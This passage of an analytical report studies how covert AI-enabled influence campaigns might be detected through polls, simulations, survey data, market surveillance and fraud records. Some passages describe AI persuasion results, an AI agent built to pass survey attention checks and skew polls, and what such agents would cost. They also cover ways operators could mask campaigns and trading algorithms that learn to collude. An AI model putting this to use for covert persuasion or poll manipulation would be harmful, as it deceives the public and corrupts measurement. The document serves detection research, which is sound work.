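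A case from Chile shows how easily analysts' findings about active accounts can lead to suspicion of manipulation. During mass protests over inequality in late 2019, the government gave prosecutors a report on social media activity that, according to Dazed, covered 60 million comments. MercoPress' *Piñera triggers more riots as he claims many videos on the protests* (2019) states that the report traced a fifth of tweets about the unrest to outside the country and listed K-pop fans among the most active accounts. The same month, President Sebastián Piñera claimed that foreign governments had joined a disinformation campaign. The attorney general replied that the images his office had analysed so far did not come from abroad, and the head of Chile's human rights institute said that most of the material it had reviewed was authentic. Protesters then called a "K-Pop rally" in central Santiago,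 where thousands of people banged pots and chanted against the government.

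## Shifts in beliefs and social behaviour

Analysts could look for manipulation's intended effects on what people believe and do, instead of looking for coordinated networks, which can post for months without changing anyone's mind. Opinion polls cover people who never post, such as listeners to the radio station in the Central African Republic. They might also detect unintended bias in a popular chatbot. The main obstacle is that most campaigns probably change average opinion very little.

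### How large a poll would have to be

Suppose two polls, a month apart, ask different random samples about a policy that half the country supports. An analyst wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of δ, using a test that wrongly reports a shift 5 per cent of the time when there is none. Each poll then needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 3.92 / δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent error rate and the 80 per cent chance of detection. The factor of 2 accounts for sampling error in both polls, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split.

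To detect a three-point shift in opinion between two polls, each poll needs about 4,400 people. Detecting a one-point shift takes about 39,200 per poll, and polls of 1,000 people can reliably detect only a shift of about six points. If a campaign reaches 5 per cent of the population and moves support among those it reaches by ten points, the national average moves by half a point, and each poll needs about 157,000 people to detect the change.

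Other designs could find the same campaign with far fewer interviews:

| Design | Shift to detect | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two national polls | 0.5 points | 157,000 per poll |
| A panel, interviewed twice | 0.5 points | 15,700 |
| Two polls of only the people targeted | 10 points | 390 per poll |
| Two polls covering twenty equal groups, one of them targeted | 10 points in one group | 15,000 per poll |
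| Two polls in a targeted region and two in a comparison region | 5 points | 3,100 per poll |

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, so only those who change their answers add noise. The figure in the table assumes that 5 per cent of panel members do so between interviews. However, members drop out, and asking them about politics every month may itself change their views.

Polling the targeted group is by far the cheapest option, but the analyst has to know who the targets are. Checking twenty groups at once requires a stricter statistical test and works only if the operator's targets match one of the groups. If the operator reached 5 per cent of every group, each group would move by half a point, and dividing the population into groups would not help.

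The regional design assumes that everyone the campaign reached lives in one region with a tenth of the population. Subtracting the change in a similar region removes the effect of national news, which a larger sample cannot do, but each poll needs twice as many people as it would for a simple before-and-after comparison of the same shift.

All these figures account only for sampling error. If supporters of the policy become 2 per cent more willing than opponents to answer a pollster, perhaps after some good news, measured support rises by half a percentage point even though nobody has changed their mind. A poll of 157,000 people would still contain this error, and its small margin of error would not reflect it.

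### What AI persuasion experiments have measured

The ten-point shift in this example is close to what experiments have found when people agree to talk to an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group.

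Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. However, telling GPT-4o to use information reduced the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This matters for monitoring because an operator who gains little from personal data has little reason to give each person a different argument.

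Operators don't need the best models either. The team had a small, freely downloadable model generate at least twelve candidate replies, and trained a second model to choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine.

In a later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers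 raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI account posing as an ordinary forum user would need similar limits to avoid looking suspicious. It would still argue roughly as well as an elite debater, and one operator could run hundreds of such accounts.

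In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion during real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland by randomly assigning people to talk with a model that promoted one of the two leading candidates. According to a summary of the study, the effects on candidate preference were larger than those typical of video advertisements, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. As Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so a covert campaign might work differently.

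Hiding that a chatbot is an AI may not make it much more persuasive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and found no difference in its effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased. An operator may therefore gain more from hiding an account's political allegiance than from hiding that a machine writes its posts.

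AI can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when told to argue for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when told to argue against it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the increase.

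In that study, the researchers also asked participants to write a mock social media post. Conversations against a conspiracy theory changed these posts a great deal, while conversations promoting one had little effect on them. People can apparently come to believe something without becoming more willing to say it in public. A monitor that tracks only posts could miss such a change, which is the best argument for measuring beliefs as well.

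The timing of a poll matters too, because most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

If 5 per cent of a country had one such conversation, and a point on the agreement scale equalled a point of support, average opinion would at first move by about 0.6 points. Two polls of 94,000 people each could detect that shift. Ten months later the shift would be less than 0.1 points, and each poll would need more than four million people to detect it. A campaign that talked to people repeatedly over months might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

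### Why laboratory effects shrink

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, whereas an operator first has to get people to read or reply. Chen and colleagues tried to measure how hard that is. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and got 55 conversations. When they offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. They estimate that the same advertisement would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes if it reached 130 million American adults.

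A change of 57,000 votes among 130 million people is 0.04 percentage points. Detecting it would take two polls of roughly 20 million people each. Yet 57,000 votes in the right places could decide a close election. This is a serious problem for the first premise of the argument for monitoring, at least for national polls.

Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbot with ordinary campaign videos, which were about as persuasive in their survey experiments. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would remain outside the survey, where people don't have to concentrate. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest figure for videos but assumed that the chatbot kept its full effect. On that basis, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with videos.

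This comparison depends almost entirely on those assumptions. At the median estimate of 14 per cent, videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The study is more convincing on the difficulty of attracting an audience, because it measured that directly.

AI swarms might avoid part of this difficulty, since their accounts can join conversations that people are already having. They would mostly have to rely on short posts, which are less persuasive than a dialogue but still have some effect. In the 2025 experiments, reading one 200-word message shifted people's views by about seven points. However, those people had agreed to read the message, unlike someone scrolling past a reply on X.

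The best-known study of a real influence operation found no meaningful relationship between exposure to it and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Gregory Eady and colleagues, writing in Nature Communications in 2023, examined the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran before the 2016 US election. They linked repeated surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans to the accounts these people followed on Twitter, and estimated how many of the agency's posts each could have seen. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom presumably already agreed with much of the content.

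A sample of that size can't rule out a small effect, and the agency's posts were not personal conversations. Still, the study gives a reason to expect much smaller effects from a real campaign than from an experiment, because the people an operator reaches most easily are often those whose views can shift the least.

### Simulated campaigns

Testing a large covert campaign on a real population would be unethical, so some researchers simulate one. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen et al., 2026) describes a simulated online discussion among 200 people. Each was played by a language model given a real Reddit user's opinions and a measure of how often that user had changed position. The researchers then added 80 AI agents that always argued against the initial majority, and ran the discussion for 50 rounds.

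| Topic | Position the agents argued for | Final share without agents | Final share with agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the initial consensus, which they describe as weak for capitalism. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because without agents 89 per cent of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism, a larger majority than for abortion or feminism. It is safer to conclude that the same campaign can have very different effects on different topics, in ways nobody can yet predict. An alarm threshold that suits one topic may therefore be wrong for another.

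The researchers also removed the agents partway through the abortion discussion. When the agents left after round 10, opposition ended only 1 point higher than it would have without them, compared with 5.5 points higher when they left after round 30. Late detection might therefore come after the accounts responsible had gone. The lasting shift differs from the experiments with real people, whose opinions mostly drifted back. The simulated people kept hearing from one another, which could sustain a shift, but language models may also be unusually likely to follow a majority.

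Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger population of 10,000 civilians in *IO Factory*. Two of them, Schroeder and Cha, also worked on the paper about malicious swarms. The team ran 13 pairs of simulations for each campaign. One run in each pair also included 1,000 AI operators, which went through ten phases from reconnaissance to evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operators raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. In a separate campaign, they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

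Olejnik and colleagues stress that these numbers are little evidence of how persuasive a real campaign would be. Whenever a civilian in their simulation sees a relevant post, a formula updates the civilian's opinion by multiplying factors such as the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in its source and a rate that the researchers set in advance. A higher rate would have produced larger shifts. There was also one operator for every ten civilians, a far larger share than a real campaign could expect, and the operators reached about half of the civilians. He and colleagues' simulation had two agents for every five people.

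*IO Factory* shows how weakly posts and beliefs can be connected. Its campaigns on Russia and on eating insects moved opinion by the same amount, but by the end, posts about trust in Russia made up 2.9 per cent of what civilians wrote and posts about eating insects only 1.0 per cent. An analyst judging by the volume of discussion would have thought the Russia campaign was about three times as successful. Like the results from Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram, this finding needs to be checked against real people before anyone relies on it.

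### When opinion departs from its expected course

He and colleagues argue that each message in a manipulation campaign can look genuine, so the influence is visible only in how opinion shifts overall. They call for models that learn from data how beliefs normally change. A monitor could use such a model to forecast opinion and raise an alarm when actual opinion departs from the forecast.

Suppose that 50 per cent of a country supports a policy, 20 per cent is undecided and 30 per cent is opposed. In a normal week, 5 per cent of the undecided become supporters and another 5 per cent become opponents, while equal numbers move the other way, so the totals stay constant. A campaign then raises the share of undecided people who become opponents each week from 5 to 8 per cent. After ten weeks, opposition has grown by 3.9 percentage points, but support has fallen by only 0.8.

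An analyst who tracked only support would need polls of more than 50,000 people to notice the change. One who tracked opposition would need about 2,300 people per poll, but would have to wait the ten weeks. A weekly panel of about 5,300 people, of whom some 1,060 would be undecided, could detect the higher rate in the first week, because it records who changes position and in which direction. Early detection would be especially valuable if opinions settle as quickly as they did in He and colleagues' simulation.

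A serious objection is that real events also cause opinion to depart from the forecast. A scandal, a price rise, a strong debate performance or an honest advertising campaign could double the rate at which undecided people become opponents. A more accurate forecast would not solve this, because nobody predicted the event.

Comparing regions helps separate a campaign's effect from that of a news event when the event is national and the campaign is local. A sudden change only among one platform's users would also be suspicious if the news reached everyone. Operators can defeat both comparisons by promoting a real scandal that is already changing opinion. Because the shift then has two causes, even a perfect measurement of its size would not show how much of it the operator caused.

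### An alert system for social behaviour

Polls can measure only what someone has thought to ask about. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) introduces PuLSE, a method for finding unexpected changes in what people say they are doing. The researchers tested it on 137,154 posts from Reddit's r/ChatGPT community, written between December 2022 and November 2025.

PuLSE works in four steps:

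1. Software turns the posts from an initial period into a set of recurring topics, 64 in this test, without anyone choosing them in advance. A language model then gives each topic a readable description.
2. People choose which topics to watch.
3. Every day, a statistical test compares how common each chosen topic has been since monitoring began with how common it was before. The test raises an alert once the evidence shows that it has grown by more than 5 per cent of its earlier level.
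4. A separate test checks whether the topics still describe new posts well. If they don't, the software learns a new set from all the posts so far.

The most important alert concerned people using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy. Posts about this began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. PuLSE would have raised an alert as early as 29 October, five and a half months after the release but about six months before an update that made the model unusually flattering drew wide public attention to its behaviour.

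PuLSE has a stronger guarantee than a CUSUM rule. In this test, the probability of ever giving a false alert about any of the watched topics was at most 10 per cent, no matter how long the monitoring continued. The guarantee resets whenever someone changes the list of topics, so false alerts could still build up over many revisions. It also covers only whether a topic has really become more common, so an alert about a harmless fad would count as correct.

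The October date is a best case, because Dai and colleagues ran the test on past data, knowing that therapy had turned out to be important, and picked the relevant topic by hand. With the topics the software had learned by March 2023, the test never gave an alert, because the early version of the therapy topic described later posts poorly. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would also have set off an alert around October, but Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought them worth watching.

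The delay was probably partly due to the low number of posts. The community averaged only about two posts about therapy a day, so an increase took months to stand out from chance. The low number would also make the measure easy to manipulate. An operator who added two convincing posts a day could double it and might set off a false alert.

Posts are also an imperfect record of behaviour. Dai and colleagues found that posts about programming with ChatGPT became less common, most likely because people took it for granted or had moved to specialist forums. Emotional use, by contrast, was overrepresented in posts. At least 30 per cent of complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release involved emotional use, although such topics made up 1.9 per cent of messages in OpenAI's usage data.

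No operator was behind the rise in therapy posts, so this did not test whether manipulation can be detected. It resembles the case of the chatbot with an accidental lean. PuLSE seems well suited to such changes, which are slow, lasting and visible in how people describe their own lives. This kind of test would catch a covert campaign aimed at an election only if the campaign ran for a long time or was very large.

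### When AI answers the survey

A newer weakness of polls and panels is that an AI agent may be filling in the answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program built to complete online surveys as an invented person. It keeps a record of its earlier answers, moves the mouse like a human and makes typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which pollsters use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

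Westwood also showed that an operator can instruct such a program to push a poll's results in a chosen direction. If opinion is evenly divided and 1 per cent of respondents (ten in a poll of 1,000) are agents that all give the same answer, support for that answer appears to rise by half a percentage point. The campaign in the first example achieved a shift of the same size by persuading real people. An operator could also hide a campaign by having agents give the answers that its targets have stopped giving.

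Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and later papers overstate the danger and confuse different risks. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Some apparent bots are in fact people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman traced many to workers abroad who fill in surveys for money.

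The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, several AI agents, and respondents from seven online platforms. Five of the 12 detection tests caught many agents and rarely flagged the people surveyed in person. These five included checks for unnatural typing and for responses that followed instructions in transparent text, which only software would read.

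Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed any of the five. On the platforms, the share ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with most of the others between 9 and 20 per cent. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in a separate pilot on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Their answers may not be their own, though this is a different problem from fully automated respondents.

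Chen and colleagues and the 2025 British study both recruited through Prolific, whose low failure rate suggests that AI agents did not produce the main results of these persuasion experiments. A monitor that combined polls from several platforms would be more vulnerable to distortion by AI respondents. If their share grew from 5 to 8 per cent, and they were ten points more favourable to a policy than real people, measured support would rise by 0.3 points without any campaign.

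Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent. The final version passed every test it faced, though its designer did not try to evade one of the five. They think such agents are unlikely to be common, because each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. This reasoning applies to people who take surveys for money, but an influence operation doesn't need to make a profit. Shifting a poll of 157,000 people by half a point would take 1,570 completed surveys, or less than $10,000 at that price, if the operator could get that many false identities past the platform's checks.

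Pollsters can make this harder by changing their tests often and keeping them secret, because the agent succeeded only when its designer knew what to expect. They can also recruit people at random from a list of addresses, which stops anyone from signing up large numbers of invented respondents, or interview people in person. Both methods cost much more per answer than an online panel of volunteers, so the very large samples needed to detect a small shift become even harder to afford.

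## Anomalies in markets, fraud and consumer spending

An operator has to risk real money to fake demand for a share, while inventing a survey respondent costs only a few dollars. Trades and card payments also leave a time-stamped record whether or not anyone asks about them, so investigators can often work out who acted first, which is a clear advantage over opinion polls. But these data cover only manipulation that moves money, which excludes most of the political campaigns of 2026.

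### What regulators record

The fullest record of this kind is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US shares and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, required it after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes. Exchanges and brokers report when each order originates, where they send it, and any change, cancellation or execution.

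According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) approved in 2016 allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. Cost cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

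The original plan also included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics objected to a government-mandated file on everyone who owns shares, and the SEC removed these details in stages between 2020 and January 2026. Regulators now see an anonymised code for each customer and need other sources, such as requests to brokers, to identify the person. Population-level monitoring of social media could work in much the same way: analysts would look for patterns first and ask for names only when they found something suspicious.

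Disputes over the database continued after the names were removed. A class action has challenged the SEC's authority to require it, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the way it was funded. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Firms must keep reporting in the meantime. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

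The CAT is too slow to provide an early alarm. To save money, the SEC relaxed the deadline for linking an order's separate records into one history. The linked version is now due at 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the trade, according to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), although regulators can ask for an interim version. The database is still useful for reconstructing an event afterwards. For example, the SEC cited CAT data in the prosecution of an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of a client's large order), according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

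### From an unusual price to an inquiry

A share price can jump simply because the whole market did, so analysts calculate an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. Analysts estimate both from past prices. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5 per cent, the predicted return is 0.6 per cent. If the share actually rises by 4.6 per cent, the abnormal return is 4 percentage points. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return, which can reveal a leak that moved the price gradually.

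The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, uses a related method to look for insider dealing before takeovers. Until 2024 it compared each share's return with that share's own average rather than with the market's return. It flagged a takeover if the cumulative abnormal return over the two days before the announcement was higher than 90 per cent of the values from an earlier comparison period. This threshold would have flagged about 10 per cent of takeovers even in a market with no insider dealing.

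*A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* (Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues, 2024) describes how events such as the Covid pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine could distort the statistic. The new version uses prices at five-minute intervals and adds a comparison with other shares. If many shares are moving abnormally at the same time, the movement is not treated as evidence of a leak about one company.

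Even the improved measure flags many takeovers. The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* reports abnormal price rises before 41.1 per cent of takeover announcements in 2025. The FCA cautions that analysts or journalists may simply have guessed the target. By comparison, it has opened 33 investigations into potential market abuse since the start of 2020, according to City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press*.

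A stricter measure uses traders' behaviour as well as the price. It counts traders who rarely trade a share, then buy or sell much more of it in the right direction before important news and make a large profit. In the FCA's latest figures, only 0.5 per cent of trading took place at a sensitive enough time to justify this check, and 5.5 per cent of that, or less than 0.03 per cent of all trading, looked anomalous. The measure is so selective because it relies on when the news came out and which way the price went. A monitor has neither piece of information while a campaign is still running.

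People must then review what the software flags. Markets Media reported that staff at the Nasdaq exchange reviewed 387,260 alerts in 2015 and referred 689 cases, or one for every 562 alerts, to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. FINRA's investigators identify who traded, which accounts profited and how those people might have known the news. An insider-trading investigation typically takes six to eight months, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA VP Describes Insider Trading Detection Program*, and FINRA sent more than 450 insider-trading referrals to the SEC and other authorities in 2023.

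This is a better record than anyone has for influence operations, and it depends on conditions that social media lacks. The law defines insider dealing, brokers must identify their customers, and investigators can demand documents. Without these conditions, investigators could not have explained most of the price movements behind the 387,260 alerts.

### Two false reports and the speed of the market

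On the morning of 22 May 2023, an image that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It had first appeared on Facebook, and experts thought that someone had probably made it with AI. Fox Business' *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter, sparking further AI concerns* gives the times:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:06 | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, begins to fall |
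| 10:09 | The index is down 0.26% |
| 10:11 | The index is positive again |
| 10:13 | News of the hoax surfaces, by Fox Business's account |
| 10:27 | The local fire department publicly denies the explosion |

Gold and US government bonds rose briefly, as they tend to when investors are frightened (Marcelo, 2023, *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*). The rise makes it more plausible that the image caused the fall in stocks, though the timing is still the main evidence.

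An alarm based on prices could hardly have helped. If the index typically moves by about 1 per cent a day, it typically moves by about 0.09 per cent in three minutes, so a fall of 0.26 per cent is about three standard deviations. If price changes followed a normal distribution, an alarm set at that level would go off falsely about once every three trading days. Actual price changes have heavier tails, so false alarms would be more frequent. The alarm would have come at 10:09, two minutes before the market had recovered by itself. Analysts also could not have made the signal clearer by subtracting the market's movement, because the S&P 500 more or less is the market.

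Monitoring posts might have gained a few minutes, but a real explosion at the Pentagon would also cause a sudden rise in posts. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), noticed a more useful clue, which was that nobody else had posted pictures, videos or first-hand accounts. Software could in principle count independent witnesses without having to judge whether an image looks artificial. The check would be weaker against an AI swarm, which could fabricate posts from other witnesses.

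The Pentagon image may not have been an attempt to manipulate the market. Its origin remained unclear, and its first known poster also shared material about the QAnon conspiracy theory. Hoaxes can also move prices without AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015) puts the resulting loss at $136 billion in share value within three minutes.

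A much larger episode came on 7 April 2025, when investors were anxious about President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m., his adviser Kevin Hassett gave a noncommittal answer on television about a possible 90-day pause. At 10:11 a small X account, Hammer Capital, posted that Trump was considering one. An account with 850,000 followers repeated this two minutes later, followed by CNBC and Reuters. The White House denied the claim. GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion dollar* (2025) reports that share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

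The measured swing therefore begins three minutes before the first known post. The window used to calculate it may be slightly wider than the price movement. But whoever runs Hammer Capital said that the information came from "trading desks", so the rumour may have been circulating privately before it reached X. If it was, prices would have given a monitor an earlier signal than public posts.

In both cases an alarm would have shown traders only that prices were moving, which they could already see. They needed to know whether the report was true, and in 2025 they could learn that only from a White House denial or from someone who had watched the 8:30 interview closely. Economic monitoring is more useful afterwards. Anyone who bought shares just before 10:11 and sold them before the denial would have made a large profit, and the CAT should contain those orders. Regulators could look for accounts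 that traded this way around several hoaxes, since repeated success would be much harder to explain as luck.

### Fraud reports arrive late

Fraud is a more promising target, because it usually lasts for weeks or months and every successful case involves a payment. The official figures are large but hard to use for early warning. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced in March 2025 that Americans had reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25 per cent more than the year before. An analyst tracking only the number of reports would have missed this increase, because the number hardly changed, at about 2.6 million. The share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent.

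More persuasive AI-written messages could explain such a pattern, but so could a shift towards investment scams, which take more from each victim. Victims usually can't tell whether AI was involved. Someone who pays a ransom after hearing a cloned voice knows only that the caller sounded like a grandson, and either a person or a chatbot could have written a polished email. A count of reports that mention AI would therefore measure public awareness of AI as well as its use.

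Most fraud victims never report it. In an FTC staff study from 2021, only 4.8 per cent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Suppose a fraud ring uses chatbots to take money from 2,000 people over ten weeks. At that rate there would be 96 reports, or 1.4 a day, among the 7,100 or so that the FTC receives daily. Random variation in the daily total would be about 60 times as large. The reports would stand out only if software grouped them by a shared script, phone number or website. They would also arrive late, since a victim of a romance or investment scam may not realise for months that anything is wrong.

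A bank can see many customers sending money to the same new account before any of them suspects a fraud. A telephone company can see one number calling thousands of strangers and hanging up after a few seconds. Banks and telephone companies already use such patterns to block individual payments and calls, but there is little public evidence on whether their aggregate data have revealed a new AI-assisted scam before victims' complaints did. This would be fairly easy to test on past data by comparing the date when payments first became unusual with the date of the first cluster of complaints. The main obstacle is that different organisations hold the payment, call and complaint records.

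Consumer spending data have the same strengths but are harder to interpret. Analysts could calculate abnormal sales the same way as abnormal returns. If a brand of baby food sells 12 per cent less in a week when its competitors sell 2 per cent less, its abnormal change is −10 percentage points. A false rumour about contamination spread by AI-run accounts could cause that drop, but so could a true report of contamination, an open boycott or an empty warehouse.

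Researchers can see how manipulation affects a consumer market when they know which products have fake reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) identified such products by monitoring private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to review them on Amazon. The number of reviews and the average rating rose briefly, then ratings fell and one-star reviews increased after the sellers stopped buying reviews. This pattern is fairly distinctive, but disappointed customers leave one-star reviews only after they have bought the product.

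### Programs that fall into step

Market data also contain coordination that nobody planned. Many trading programs read the same headlines and react within milliseconds, so thousands of nearly simultaneous sales may come from firms that have never communicated. Breaking news causes a similar problem on social media, where unconnected users post about the same event at once. Trading programs that learn from experience can also become coordinated without any shared event.

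In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price too, and then both gradually returned to the higher prices.

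In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found something similar in simulated financial markets. Their AI traders had private information about what an asset was worth. Traders who compete fully on such information trade aggressively, which pushes the price towards the true value and uses up the profit. The AI traders learned to trade less aggressively, so they all earned more and the price became less informative.

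This happened in two ways. When others did little random trading, the AI traders could infer from the price that a rival had become too aggressive, and they learned to punish it. When random trading was heavy, they didn't need punishment. Aggressive strategies sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the AI traders gave them up too soon. Because they all learned the same way, they all ended up trading cautiously.

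These traders would look coordinated to an analyst using a null model of independent behaviour, and in a sense they are. But they aren't hiding a sponsor or deceiving anyone, so this isn't AI-enabled manipulation as defined here, even though other investors lose by it. The second kind would be especially hard to interpret because it involves no threats or signals that an investigator could find. If such behaviour has already spread through a market, it will also be part of the baseline. Both studies used simulations, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is.

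### Combining prices with posts

Some organisations already combine economic data with communications data, mostly for investigations. FINRA's staff compare trades with public news and information from companies. Global Trading's *Nasdaq to integrate generative AI into global market surveillance offering* reports that Nasdaq said it sees a use for news and social media in its surveillance signals. Markets Media's *Nasdaq Embeds AI Capabilities in Surveillance Platform* reports that a Nasdaq pilot with the Saudi market regulator detected 80 per cent of the pump-and-dump schemes in a historical sample. In these schemes, promoters talk up a share they own and then sell it. The 80 per cent figure is a sensitivity, so it does not show how many alarms would be false in live use.

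Research on companies targeted by false stories suggests that slower campaigns show up only weakly in share prices. *Characterizing Fake News Targeting Corporations* (2024) compared monthly bursts of fake news with share valuations, reputation and employee stress. A company's valuation fell by 0.2 standard deviations after one burst, which is much smaller than the shifts a standard alarm rule catches quickly. The study also identified the bursts retrospectively.

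Requiring two signals at once should reduce false alarms, but by less than if the signals were independent, because real news causes both. Suppose posts about a company are unusually numerous on 1 per cent of trading days, and its abnormal return is unusually large on 1 per cent. If the two were independent, they would coincide about once in 40 years. If half of the unusual returns fall on days with unusual posts, they coincide more than once a year for each company, or about 1,260 times a year across 1,000 companies.

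The order of trades and negative stories is more informative than the fact that they coincide. In the case of Farmland Partners, an American property company, the people behind a fake report had bet against its shares before publishing, according to CU Boulder (2025). A system that matched large new bets with the negative stories that followed could find such cases if it could link trading accounts to authors. It would also flag honest short sellers, who investigate a company, bet against it and then publish what they found, so an investigator would still have to check whether each report is true.

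## The data needed and the privacy cost

A system that matched trades with the authors of negative stories would need records from brokers, platforms and publishers, and no single organisation holds them all. The data for other signals are scattered too:

| Signal | Data needed | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume of posts, share of AI text | Public posts with their text and times | Platforms, and outsiders who can collect them |
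| Coordination | The same, plus an identifier for each account and a record of what it shared | Platforms, and to some extent outsiders |
| Exposure | How many people saw each post, and in which groups | Platforms only |
| Shifts in belief | Answers to the same questions from repeated large samples | Polling companies and universities |
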